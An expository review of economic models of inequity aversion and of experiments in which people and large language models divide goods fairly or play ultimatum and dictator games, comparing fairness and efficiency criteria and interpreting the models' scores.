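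Uᵢ = xᵢ − (αᵢ / (n − 1)) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − (βᵢ / (n − 1)) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over everybody else. The parameter α, often called envy, measures how much it bothers a person to have less than others. The parameter β, often called guilt, measures how much it bothers them to have more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1, never reaching 1, and that it is no larger than α.

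With two people, each is compared only with the other. Under (80, 40), person 1 is ahead by 40 and has an adjusted utility of 80 − 40β, while person 2 has 40 − 40α. If person 1's β is 0.25 and person 2's α is 0.5, the adjusted utilities are 70 and 20.

Someone with β = 0.5 who is ahead of another person is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to them. At β = 1, they would be willing to throw a dollar away just to shrink their lead. Fehr and Schmidt found this implausible, but they set no upper limit on α. A person with α = 4 who is behind would pay a dollar to make the other person lose $1.25.

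Within these limits, person 1 would never give up good 3 out of guilt. Moving to (45, 65) would leave person 1 with 45 − 20α instead of 80 − 40β, and 80 − 40β is always larger because α is at least as large as β and β is below 1. A participant who dislikes inequality can therefore still keep the more unequal division.

### Own payoff, the minimum and the total

In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) suspected that earlier experiments had made inequity aversion look more common than it is. Much of the evidence came from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests a split and the other player can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Rejecting a low offer reduces inequality, but it also punishes the proposer.

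Their two-person formula allows for several motives. If B chooses and A is the other person, then

U_B = (1 − w) × (B's payoff) + w × (A's payoff).

The weight w equals ρ when B is ahead and σ when B is behind, and it falls if A has behaved badly. Fehr and Schmidt's two-person formula is the special case in which ρ = β and σ = −α, so a person who is behind counts the other's gains as losses. Charness and Rabin instead proposed that both weights are positive and ρ is larger, which describes a person who wants everyone to have more and cares most about whoever has least.

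For any number of people, they mix a person's own payoff with the lowest payoff and the total:

Vᵢ = (1 − λ) × xᵢ + λ × [δ × minimum + (1 − δ) × total].

Here λ measures how much the person cares about the group, and δ measures how much of that concern goes to the worst-off. A selfish person has λ = 0. In the two-person case, the formulas are related by σ/ρ = 1 − δ, so someone who gives no weight to a person ahead of them has δ = 1.

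### From participant to planner

One way to get a planner's rule is to add up everyone's adjusted utilities. Suppose that everyone has the same α and β. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the richer of two people loses β times the gap and the poorer loses α times the gap, so the planner maximizes

total − (α + β) × gap.

With more people, the gap becomes the sum of the gaps between all pairs, divided by n − 1.

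The other way is to take a single person and remove the self-interest. Setting λ = 1 in the Charness–Rabin formula leaves what they call the disinterested criterion:

δ × minimum + (1 − δ) × total.

This is Roberts's mixture again, with the total in place of the average. In the table, k stands for α + β.

| Division | Total − k × gap | Best when | δ × minimum + (1 − δ) × total | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
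| (80, 40) | 120 − 40k | k < 0.5 | 120 − 80δ | δ < 2/3 |
| (45, 65) | 110 − 20k | 0.5 < k < 1.67 | 110 − 65δ | δ > 2/3 |
| (45, 40), good 3 discarded | 85 − 5k | 1.67 < k < 3 | 85 − 45δ | Never |
| (35, 35), good 2 discarded | 70 | k > 3 | 70 − 35δ | Never |

The choice moves from (80, 40) to (45, 65) where 120 − 40k = 110 − 20k, which gives k = 0.5, or where 120 − 80δ = 110 − 65δ, which gives δ = 2/3. These are the same switching point on two scales. For two people, the gap equals the total minus twice the minimum, so the Fehr–Schmidt planner maximizes

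(1 − k) × total + 2k × minimum.

Up to k = 1, this ranks outcomes as the Charness–Rabin planner does with δ = 2k/(1 + k), and at k = 1 both apply maximin. Beyond k = 1, the total has a negative weight, so extra points for the better-off person make an outcome worse. A Charness–Rabin planner never gives the total a negative weight. Giving someone an unused good raises the total and can't lower the minimum, so this planner never prefers to discard it.

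If person 1 has 45 points and person 2 has 40, giving good 3 to person 2 adds 25 points. Person 2 goes from 5 points behind to 20 points ahead, so the gap grows by 15. The planner discards good 3, wasting those 25 points, when 15k exceeds 25, or k exceeds about 1.67.

The straight-line form has an odd consequence. Suppose one person is one point behind and k = 1.5. By the same calculation, the planner would give that person a spare good worth up to 6 points but throw away one worth 50. Most people would presumably be more reluctant to throw away the more valuable good. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that a constant trade-off between income and inequality might not be realistic but kept it for simplicity.

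With three people, the two planners can disagree even when little is wasted. In Herreiner and Puppe's choice between (45, 45, 45) and (47, 45, 52), the minimum is the same and the second total is nine points higher, so a Charness–Rabin planner picks the second division at any δ below 1. The gaps between the three pairs of people in the second division add up to 14. The Fehr–Schmidt planner halves that sum and multiplies it by k, so it picks the equal division once 7k exceeds 9, or k exceeds about 1.29.

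### Simple games for money

Charness and Rabin tested the competing motives on 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley, who made 1,697 decisions in 29 games. The most direct tests were dictator games, in which player B alone chooses. The payoffs below list A's first. A hundred units were worth a dollar in Berkeley and about 70 cents in Barcelona.

- When B could choose (750, 400) or (400, 400), 31% held A down to 400, although letting A have 750 would have cost them nothing.
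- When (750, 375) was the alternative to (400, 400), about half gave up 25 to put A far ahead of themselves.
- None of 36 people chose (0, 0) over (800, 200).
- Giving up 100 so that A gained 400 appealed to 73% when it produced (600, 600), but to only 33% when it produced (700, 500) and left B behind.

The second result is hard to reconcile with inequity aversion, since these people gave up money to create a gap that left them with less than the other person. Overall, 97% of the dictator choices were consistent with Charness and Rabin's social-welfare preferences and 75% with inequity aversion. The 97% overstates how well social-welfare preferences predict choices, because they ruled out one of the two options in only 62 of the 232 decisions. In those 62, people chose the remaining option 87% of the time. Inequity aversion ruled out one option in 106 decisions, and people chose the other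 in only 46% of them, so social-welfare preferences still predicted choices much better.

Participants also respond to how others have treated them. In Barcelona, 48% of people gave up 25 to raise player A's payoff from 400 to 750 when A had made no move. The share fell to 7% when A had first turned down 550 each. A planner dividing goods among strangers has no earlier treatment to respond to, so estimates from games where A moves first don't apply directly to the planner's choice.

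Even the estimates that allow for A's behavior don't determine what a planner would choose. Charness and Rabin fitted one set of weights to all of B's choices and found ρ = 0.424 and σ = 0.023. Removing the self-interest from this average person gives δ = 1 − σ/ρ, or about 0.95, and a planner with that δ picks (45, 65). Adding up the adjusted utilities of two such people gives k = ρ − σ, or about 0.40, and a planner with that k picks (80, 40). The two answers differ because adding the utilities restores each person's self-interest, which sums to the group's total payoff. The estimate of σ is too close to zero to determine δ precisely, but the conflict between the two methods is general and applies equally to parameters that researchers estimate for language models from economic games.

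Charness and Rabin also ran two games that come close to putting a person in a planner's position. Person C divided money between A and B, and C's own payoff was the same either way and unknown until the end. Of 24 people, 46% chose (400, 400) over (750, 375). Of another 22, 82% chose (400, 400) over (1200, 0). If C's payoff is not the lowest, choosing (400, 400) requires a δ above 0.93 in the first game and above 0.5 in the second. Choosing (45, 65) in the three-good problem requires a δ above 2/3, which lies between those thresholds, so if these small groups are any guide, between 46% and 82% of people would choose it.

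### Economists and everyone else

Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, tried to separate the motives more cleanly. They recruited 586 students from introductory economics courses in Berlin. Most of the students chose once among three ways of paying three people. In most versions, the student choosing was person 2, whose payoff was the same under every option. The table shows four of the 13 versions, each with 30 students and payoffs in German marks.

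| Position of person 2 | Highest total | Middle option | Lowest total | Shares choosing each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (21, 9, 3) | (17, 9, 4) | (13, 9, 5) | 40%, 23%, 37% |
| Richest | (11, 12, 2) | (8, 12, 3) | (5, 12, 4) | 27%, 20%, 53% |
| Poorest | (14, 4, 5) | (11, 4, 6) | (8, 4, 7) | 60%, 7%, 33% |
| Middle | (16, 8, 5) | (13, 8, 3) | (10, 8, 1) | 70%, 27%, 3% |

In the last row, the first option is at least as good for everyone as the others, but the Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts the third because it brings the richest person's payoff closest to the decider's. Only one student in 30 chose the third. When Engelmann and Strobel changed the payoffs so that the first option cost the decider 2 marks out of a possible 9, 77% still chose it.

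The version with the richest decider has the same switching point as the three-good problem, δ = 2/3. Twice as many students maximized the lowest payoff as maximized the total. But a fifth chose the middle option, which is optimal under the Charness–Rabin form only when δ is exactly 2/3. In a similar version, some students who chose the middle option said they wanted a compromise between efficiency and fairness. A power mean can favor a compromise in cases where a linear mixture switches directly from one extreme option to the other.

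Engelmann and Strobel pooled the data and estimated that an extra mark for the lowest payoff multiplied the odds of choosing an option by 1.49, and an extra mark in the total payoff by 1.23. Inequity aversion explained no significant further variation. When they left the lowest payoff out of the analysis, the Fehr–Schmidt measure of inequity aversion became highly significant, which suggests that it was a proxy for concern about the worst-off.

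Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, challenged this result on the grounds that economics students choose their subject and learn in their first semester that efficiency is desirable. They reran two of the games with new participants. In the game where the decider was the poorest player, 58% of economics and business students in Munich chose the highest total and 28% chose the most equal option. Among Munich students of other subjects, the figures were 25% and 54%. They were similar, at 33% and 52%, in a sample that combined Zurich students from outside economics with bank employees who had no college education. Political views made no detectable difference, but women were about ten percentage points more likely than men to choose the most equal option.

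Fehr and colleagues also criticized the statistics. The total, the decider's payoff and the two measures of inequality are linearly related, so the analyst has to drop one, and dropping a different one makes the effect of the total disappear. Fehr and colleagues published their critique in the *American Economic Review* in 2006, and Engelmann and Strobel wrote a further reply.

The subject-pool finding is the stronger of the two objections because it rests on several hundred new choices and holds in two cities. It undermines any claim that people in general put the total payoff first, but it supports inequity aversion less strongly. When the decider is the poorest, the most equal option also lowers the richest person's payoff the most, and as Engelmann and Strobel had pointed out, a competitive person who hates being behind would choose it too. Fixing the decider's payoff removes the temptation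 to take more money, but the decider can still compare themselves with the others.

### Choosing for other people

Herreiner and Puppe's questionnaire removed that comparison in most of its problems by making the students arbiters. They read a list of goods and the value each person placed on them, then said who should get what, and they could leave goods undistributed. A language model asked to split an inheritance is in a similar position.

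The most striking result from the questionnaire is that 70.4% of respondents discarded a low-value good to reach (49, 48). No Charness–Rabin planner with δ below 1 would do that, and a Fehr–Schmidt planner would need a k above 1. Charness and Rabin's average participant had a k of about 0.40. The two results need not conflict, since an arbiter loses nothing from the waste and discarding a small good gives up little to reach near-equality. But anyone who used the money games as the human benchmark would count the most common answer to the questionnaire as a mistake.

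*How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) asked participants recruited online to play a hotel manager choosing one drink to serve to two guests. The question didn't mention fairness. Participants saw how much each guest liked each of four drinks. In one example, the guests' values for the four drinks were 3 and 4, 5 and 8, 4 and 11, and 2 and 12. The third drink has the largest total and the second has the highest minimum, and the choice between them again switches at k = 0.5 or δ = 2/3. Each participant saw 20 such problems.

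Gates and colleagues then estimated which of four rules best described each person: the sum rule, maximin, a measure of equality, or maximax, which makes the happiest guest as happy as possible.

| Version | People | Maximin | Sum rule | Maximax | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant is the manager | 36 | 83% | 3% | 8% | 6% |
| A robot is the manager | 35 | 63% | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| Robot serving friends | 35 | 83% | 9% | 9% | 0% |
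| Robot serving strangers | 34 | 71% | 6% | 18% | 6% |
| Participant is one of the guests, without knowing which | 33 | 48% | 18% | 27% | 6% |

Maximin came first in every version, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. The version in the last row resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance, but here the veil seems to have moved people away from maximin. Some explained their choices as a gamble, saying, for example, "one of us might as well be very happy." Nobody's pay depended on the answers, and Gates and colleagues note that real stakes might have made people more cautious.

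These percentages show which rule fitted each person best, but a rule can fit best even if the person often departed from it. Drinks that gave the worst-off guest a high utility also tended to give all the guests similar utilities, so many choices counted as evidence for both maximin and equality.

### How far people keep to one rule

People choose fairly consistently within one kind of task. Engelmann and Strobel's (2007) survey, *Preferences over Income Distributions*, describes an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller in which dictators faced eight to eleven budgets with different costs of giving. The choices of about 98% of them could have come from maximizing some well-behaved utility function. In another experiment, dictators chose 21 times between keeping £20, which left the other person with nothing, and an equal payment of £x each. Of 72 people, 61 were consistent, meaning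 that if they accepted an equal payment, they also accepted every larger one.

But people can choose consistently without sharing a rule or following a simple one. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, report that 43% of the dictators in Andreoni and Miller's experiment were purely selfish, purely maximin or purely sum-maximizing. To describe the rest, Andreoni and Miller used a power mean with unequal weights on the two people's payoffs. The group they called "weakly Rawlsian" had an exponent of −0.35. Even with that exponent, a planner who weighted people equally would choose (80, 40) in the three-good problem, because the planner switches away from that division only when the exponent falls below −1.07.

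The hotel experiment gives a rough measure of how much a simple rule leaves out. Gates and colleagues fitted a mixture of the four rules to all of each person's choices. In the basic version, the fitted mixtures reproduced 75.4% of those choices, compared with 25% for guessing. Weights averaged over half of the people predicted 72.9% of the other half's choices in new problems. A language model that always applied maximin would therefore be more consistent than the people it is supposed to resemble, and this would lower its score on a test that rewards agreement with individual human answers.

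Some of the apparent irregularity is deliberate. When Gates and colleagues let participants serve the same two guests two or three times, many individual choices looked less like maximin, but taken together the choices looked much more like it. Maximin applied to each guest's total utility across rounds best described 87% of people with two rounds and 71% with three. A participant who lets one guest lose now and win later is following a rule that a test of single choices can't detect.

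People are less consistent between tasks. The experiment with the £20 choices also used several games to estimate each person's α and β. Engelmann and Strobel's survey reports that 38% of people had a β larger than their α, which Fehr and Schmidt had ruled out, and that the estimates were poor at linking a person's behavior in one game to their behavior in another. Capraro and colleagues describe a larger study in which eight standard measures of concern for others fell into three virtually unrelated clusters: altruism, punishment and inequity aversion. No single pair of parameters could produce that pattern. An AI model whose estimated α and β change from game to game therefore resembles people in this respect.

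People also choose differently when the wording changes but the payoffs don't. Capraro and colleagues review experiments in which a participant picks between an equal division for three people and an unequal one with a larger total. More people choose the equal division when it is labeled "more fair", and more choose the larger total when it is labeled "more generous". None of the formulas can account for this, since they contain only payoffs. Human answers collected with one word are therefore a poor benchmark for a model given another. Herreiner and Puppe's students were looking for a fair division, and the hotel managers were looking for a drink they would like to serve, so a model could match one group's answers and not the other's without misreading either instruction.

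## Experiments that ask for a fair division without defining fairness

The most direct way to find a model's default rule is to make it the planner, list what each good is worth to each person, and ask for a fair division without saying what "fair" means. Two studies did this on a large scale, mainly with models from 2024. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) used tens of thousands of random problems. Hosseini and Khanna used a small set of hand-built problems, most of which people had already answered. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the difficulty of interpreting the scores applies to any later test of the same kind.

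### Random problems with unequal totals

Cookson and colleagues generated problems in which fairness and efficiency conflict. Each good gets a random market value, and each person gets a total number of points. A random draw distributes each person's points over the goods in proportion to the market values, so people roughly agree on which goods are valuable. With m goods, each person's total is a random number between (50 − λ)m and (50 + λ)m, so a larger λ means more unequal totals. The default was five people, 15 goods and λ = 20, which puts totals between 450 and 1,050. Someone at the top of that range values a typical good more than twice as highly as someone at the bottom.

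The prompt instructed the model to allocate the goods fairly, give every good to somebody, and return only a list of goods and recipients, without any reasoning.

Two scores matter most. The score for the total is the division's total utility as a fraction of the largest possible total. The EF1 score is the largest fraction α for which everyone values their own share at least α times as much as anyone else's share with one good removed. The pair of people with the lowest fraction therefore determines the score for the whole division.

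Suppose person 2's values in the three-good problem double to 70, 80 and 50. The largest possible total is now 200, which requires giving person 2 everything. That division has an EF1 score of 0, because person 1 has nothing and would value person 2's share at 55 even without good 1. Maximizing Nash welfare still gives goods 1 and 3 to person 1, which scores 100% on EF1 and achieves 80% of the largest total.

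Cookson and colleagues' main baseline was an algorithm that maximizes Nash welfare, which Spliddit, a website for dividing goods, also used. The table gives average scores. Proportionality means that each of n people gets goods worth at least 1/n of the total value that person assigns to all the goods.

| | EF1 | Envy-freeness | Proportionality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 13% | 20% | 92% |
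| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 15% | 22% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 8% | 12% | 94% |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 100% | 67% | 81% | 86% |

These are averages of fractions, so GPT-4o's 35% doesn't mean that 35% of its divisions satisfied EF1. The scores for the total are also less impressive than they look. At the default settings, people have 750 points on average, and the person with the most out of five has about 950. Giving that person all 15 goods would typically reach more than 90% of the best total, and handing the goods out at random would reach roughly three-quarters. Comparing the models with the baseline is more informative, and shows that all three scored much lower on EF1 and six to eight percentage points higher on the total.

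The results of changing λ support the same reading. As totals became more unequal, the models' EF1 scores fell rapidly while their total utility stayed high. The Nash baseline kept its perfect EF1 score but lost total utility. Adding more people had a similar effect.

One result doesn't fit a preference for the highest total. When there were exactly as many goods as people, the models were more likely to give each person one good, even where this lowered the total. With five people, going from five goods to ten sharply reduced EF1 and raised the total. A planner who cared only about the total would have no reason to change its approach when the number of goods increased.

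The models' EF1 scores were also significantly higher on real problems than on random ones, even random ones with equal totals. Cookson and colleagues took 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, where everyone has 1,000 points to spread over the goods. Size may be part of the reason for the higher scores, since more than 95% of the Spliddit problems involved only two or three people, according to *Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier draft of the study by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah.

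### Social context and table layout

When Cookson and colleagues replaced the abstract "people" and "objects" with siblings dividing heirlooms after a parent's death, or with company teams dividing machines, the scores barely changed. The context was only a line long, and they suggest that more detail, such as a history of rivalry between the siblings, might change what a model does.

They also tested two ways of laying out the same numbers. The default gave one line per person, with that person's values for all the goods. The alternative gave one line per good, with everyone's values for it. The layout makes no difference to an algorithm, but the alternative makes the highest value for each good easier to spot.

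The published paper is inconsistent about the effect. According to its introduction, the line-per-good layout made Claude and Gemini slightly fairer and GPT slightly less fair, but its fifth section reports that the layout lowered EF1 for Claude and Gemini and left GPT almost unchanged. Both passages report higher totals for Claude and Gemini.

The draft probably explains the contradiction. It contains almost the same sentence as the introduction, but there the sentence summarizes an experiment on different data, where every value was a random whole number from 0 to 10. In that experiment, Claude and Gemini became slightly fairer. The sentence seems to have stayed in the paper after the dataset changed, which makes the fifth section the better guide to the published results. The effect reported in that section also makes more sense, since a layout that makes the highest bidder easy to see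 should encourage a model to give each good to that person.

The prompt with one line per good, as printed in the draft, still describes each list as one person's scores. If the models received that text, the wrong description may have confused them and caused some of the layout effect.

### Ten problems with human answers

Hosseini and Khanna gave the ten problems from Herreiner and Puppe's questionnaire to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3 70B, 100 times each. The problems have two or three people and three to six goods, and three of them include a small amount of money. The models could reason in writing and throw goods away. A second prompt converted the answer into a fixed format.

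The table shows how often the answers satisfied each criterion. A division can satisfy several at once.

| | Sum rule | Pareto optimal | Envy-free | Maximin | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4% | 45.8% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 68.7% | 40.9% | 33.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.0% | 54.1% | 51.1% | 24.1% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2% | 71.0% | 25.8% | 13.6% | 6.5% |
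| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8% | 39.7% | 38.6% | 14.4% | 7.9% |

People and models differ most clearly in the last column. Comparing agents within a column is safer than comparing columns, because some criteria are much easier to satisfy by accident. One problem, for example, has 28 envy-free divisions and only one that is exactly equal.

Problem I6 has three people and four goods:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
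|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person 2 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

The four most popular divisions among people were:

| Utilities | Total | Description | People | Models that chose it most often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (45, 45, 45) | 135 | Exactly equal | 32.6% | None |
| (48, 60, 52) | 160 | Envy-free, maximin, Pareto optimal | 28.1% | Claude (57%), GPT-4o (43%) |
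| (48, 40, 52) | 140 | Envy-free, good 2 discarded | 18.4% | Gemini (29%) |
| (48, 20, 97) | 165 | Sum rule | 7.9% | Llama (69%) |

GPT-4o chose exact equality once in 100 runs, and the other models never did. Hosseini and Khanna treat this as a failure to align with human preferences. But the most popular human answer, (45, 45, 45), achieves equality by leaving all three people worse off than they would be under (48, 60, 52). A Fehr–Schmidt planner would choose the equal division over (48, 60, 52) only if k were above about 2.1. The models' answers are wrong if the user wants a planner to copy people, but a user who wants a defensible division could well prefer them.

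Problem I7 doesn't offer the models that defense. It includes five units of money, which are worth five points to anyone.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Giving each person the good with their own number yields 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to person 2 then brings everyone to 45. This division wastes nothing and satisfies maximin, and its total of 135 is only five points below the maximum of 140. Of the human participants, 55.1% chose it, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's runs, 2% of Gemini's and none of Claude's or Llama's. The models also rarely maximized the total, doing so in 6% to 16% of runs.

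### A preference for efficiency or a shortcut

Cookson and colleagues conclude that LLMs value total welfare when asked to be fair, seemingly at the expense of envy-based fairness. Hosseini and Khanna also describe models as prioritizing efficiency. But the models could have produced these outcomes without weighing efficiency against fairness. Giving each good to whoever values it most requires only one comparison per good and produces the largest total welfare. Finding an equal division requires comparing whole shares, often after trying several combinations.

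In I6, simple procedures of this kind reproduce all the models' preferred answers. Giving each good to the person who values it most yields (48, 20, 97). Everyone has a different favorite good, so a model could also give each person their favorite and discard good 2, which yields (48, 40, 52). If it gives good 2 to person 2, who values it most, instead of discarding it, the result is (48, 60, 52). The equal division is the only one of the four in which nobody receives their favorite good, so no procedure that starts by handing out favorites can reach it.

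The models' explanations support this account. In one example from Hosseini and Khanna, GPT-4o wrote that it would find a "Max-Min Fair Allocation" and gave three people one good each, which they valued at 47, 48 and 20 respectively. It then gave the last good to the person with 47, wrongly identifying that person's total as the lowest. That person valued the last good at 5, while the person with 20 valued it at 23.

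Two problems that Hosseini and Khanna created to widen the gaps between people are stronger evidence, because in both of them a common answer is hard to justify under any of the main rules. One has these options, among others:

| Utilities | Total | Lowest | Product | Gap | Claude | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 50, 65) | 175 | 50 | 195,000 | 15 | 8% | 17% |
| (60, 75, 35) | 170 | 35 | 157,500 | 40 | 86% | 32% |
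| (50, 50, 50) | 150 | 50 | 125,000 | 0 | 6% | 10% |
| (60, 125, 20) | 205 | 20 | 150,000 | 105 | 0% | 6% |

Claude's usual answer, (60, 75, 35), is worse than (60, 50, 65) on the total, the minimum, the product and the gap. Hosseini and Khanna label it envy-free, but by their own numbers person 3 values person 2's good at 45 and their own goods at only 35. A shortcut easily explains the answer, since giving persons 1 and 2 their favorites leaves person 3, whose favorite went to person 2, with the rest.

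In the other problem, Gemini threw away a good in 80% of runs and Claude in 57%, leaving utilities of (65, 55, 45). The good was worth 10 to everyone, so giving it to person 3 would have raised the total and the minimum and halved the gap between the highest and lowest utilities. In Herreiner and Puppe's original problems, discarding a small leftover good preserved near-equality, and both people and models often did it. Here, discarding the good lowered the total without making the division more equal, so these models were not maximizing efficiency.

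The Toronto group's draft includes a test that requires little calculation, with two people and two identical goods. Person 1 values each good at 1 and person 2 values each at x, so the sum rule gives both goods to person 2 whenever x is above 1. Maximin, Nash welfare and EF1 all give each person one. The table shows how often, in 50 runs, each model split the goods.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 5 | x = 10 |
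|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 100% | 90% | 54% | 68% | 16% |
| Claude | 100% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cookson and colleagues read this as showing how each model interprets fairness, with Claude and Gemini favoring the total and GPT seeking a balance. The test rules out the explanation that an equal division was too hard to find, but it can't distinguish a concern for totals from a habit of giving each good to whoever values it most.

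Other results from the same test are evidence against any stable preference. Gemini violated anonymity by splitting the goods in every run when person 1 valued each at 2 and person 2 valued each at 1, but never when the values were reversed. GPT split the goods in 54% of runs at values of 1 and 3, but in 90% at values of 3 and 9. Claude's rate was 22% at values of 1 and 2, and 60% at 5 and 10. Under the main rules, multiplying all the values by the same number makes no difference. But the prompt described the scores as running from 0 to 10, so a model might have read a 9 as strong desire in absolute terms and not just relative to a 3.

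The ban on written reasoning probably made shortcuts more common. Hosseini and Khanna tested this indirectly by asking models to answer immediately in a fixed format with one entry per good. The most frequent answer changed in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o, five for Llama, six for Gemini and seven for Claude. Several models gave goods to the highest bidder significantly more often. Hosseini and Khanna suggest that such a template turns the task into finding the best recipient for each good. Cookson and colleagues used the same kind of template throughout. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found a similar effect in a different task, where limiting the length of models' answers lowered fairness and raised the return on investment.

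Shortcuts don't explain all of these results. Llama leaned toward the sum rule even when it could reason freely, and all four models maximized the total more often when asked for "an allocation" than when asked for a "fair" one. GPT-4o and Claude mostly picked the equal division when it appeared on a menu, which suggests that they had often failed to find it rather than rejected it. These models tended to produce high totals under particular conditions, which isn't enough to conclude that they understood "fair" to mean efficient.

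### Why the studies disagree about envy

Both studies found that models leaned toward efficiency, but only one found that they neglected envy. In Hosseini and Khanna's problems, the models produced envy-free divisions in 26% to 51% of runs, and Claude did so more often than people. In the random problems, all three models scored poorly even on the weaker EF1 criterion. The studies' designs differ in several ways that could explain the different results on envy.

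| | Cookson and colleagues | Hosseini and Khanna |
|---|---|---|
| People's totals | Unequal by default | Equal or nearly equal in the original ten problems |
| Default or typical size | Five people, 15 goods | Two or three people, three to six goods |
| Discarding goods | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Written reasoning | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Score | Average fraction, set by the worst pair | Share of answers that fully satisfy the criterion |

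Unequal totals probably matter a lot, because λ changed only the totals, and EF1 fell as they became more unequal. Scaling up one person's values doesn't change whom they envy, but it gets them more goods under the sum rule or any procedure that rewards the highest bidder. When everyone has 100 points to distribute, a person who cares little about one good must care more about another, so they will usually win something under a highest-bidder procedure. But if one person has 1,050 points and another has 450, the second may be outbid on everything.

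So it matters what the totals mean. If the points measure real benefit, as they might for machines in a company, giving one team most of the machines may be reasonable. If they only reflect how generously each person used the scale, the sum rule rewards people for writing larger numbers. The draft's prompt described the scores to the models as each person's "subjective value" for an object, with higher scores meaning greater desire, which leaves open whether one person's 9 equals another's.

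Discarding goods also makes envy easier to avoid. Gemini's most common answer in I6 was envy-free, but discarding every good would be too. In a small problem, giving each person a favorite good and discarding the rest often removes all envy. With 15 goods to hand out, giving each person a favorite allocates only the first five.

The studies' agreement about efficiency is limited because they measured it differently. Hosseini and Khanna's models often chose Pareto-optimal divisions, but many Pareto-optimal divisions fall far short of the largest total, and the models chose the sum rule's division in only 17% to 36% of runs. Cookson and colleagues measured how close each division came to the largest total, and even a careless division can score well on that measure. A model could therefore look efficient in both studies without following the sum rule.

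### What newer models might change

Cookson and colleagues expect patterns shared by several models to last, because the models may have learned them from the same training data. If the patterns instead come from shortcuts, models that calculate before answering should stop discarding useful goods and should find the equal division in I7 more often, regardless of how strongly they favor equality.

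Comparisons between the older models show no clear trend. On the draft's 0-to-10 data, the larger GPT and Claude models beat their smaller versions on EF1, Nash welfare and total utility in large problems. The larger Gemini model did better than its smaller version on total utility but worse on EF1. Hosseini and Khanna found that GPT-4 Turbo chose the sum rule's division significantly more often than GPT-4o did.

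Some of the evidence on models from 2025 and 2026 comes from different tasks. In Du's test, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol had to make one shared recommendation rather than divide goods. Han and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, as participants judging their own shares. The models were much more likely than people to call an envy-free division fair, and their approval fell sharply when a division met only weaker criteria such as EF1. Greater capability didn't bring the models closer to people. Phi-4, a small open model, matched 67.4% of individual human answers, compared with 60.9% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

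Together with the low EF1 scores of the 2024 planners, this is consistent with models recognizing envy more readily than they avoid it, but both the role and the models changed between the studies. To separate the two effects, a researcher could have a current model act as planner on I6 and I7, with time to reason, and then judge its own divisions. If the model found the equal division in I7 but still rejected the one in I6, it would more likely be objecting to making everyone worse off than taking a shortcut, because a shortcut would tend to miss both.

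## Preference parameters estimated from economic games

In the division experiments, the model was a planner handing out other people's goods. In economic games, it is a participant with money at stake, and researchers use its choices to estimate the envy (α) and guilt (β) parameters in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Most of the estimates suggest a strong dislike of unequal outcomes, even though models produced high totals as planners. These findings conflict much less than they seem to, because each game's payoffs limit what researchers can infer from the model's choices.

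### From choices to parameters

If a responder in an ultimatum game with a $10 pot rejects an offer of $2 but accepts $3, their α is between 0.33 and 0.75. Rejection leaves both players with nothing, which has a utility of zero. Accepting $2 would leave the responder $6 behind the proposer, for a utility of 2 − 6α, so the rejection implies that α is at least 0.33. Accepting $3 leaves the responder $4 behind, for a utility of 3 − 4α, so α is at most 0.75. A responder who is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of s from a pot of P has α = s / (P − 2s).

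The guilt parameter, β, is estimated from the dictator game. Keeping the whole $10 has a utility of 10 − 10β, and splitting it evenly has a utility of 5, so a dictator who splits evenly must have a β of at least 0.5. Each dollar given away reduces the dictator's payoff by $1 and the dictator's lead over the recipient by $2, so the formula predicts that dictators give nothing if β is below 0.5 and exactly half if it is above 0.5. A dictator with a β of 0.6 therefore makes the same choice as one with a β of 0.9. A gift of $3 fits the formula only if β is exactly 0.5, so researchers who observe such gifts have to add random error to it.

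An ultimatum proposer's offer is weaker evidence of guilt, because a selfish proposer who expects the other player to reject low offers will also offer a lot. The offer therefore bounds the guilt parameter β only if the researcher knows what the proposer expected.

### More guilt and less envy than people

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) had language models play both roles in the ultimatum game, with pots of up to $10 and 100 samples per setting. Six of the nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, passed a test of whether they could calculate both players' payoffs. Ross and colleagues concluded that the models generally showed less envy and more guilt than people.

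The result for envy is based on which offers the models accepted. Most models accepted lower offers than people usually do, but LLaMa 2 13B rejected every offer.

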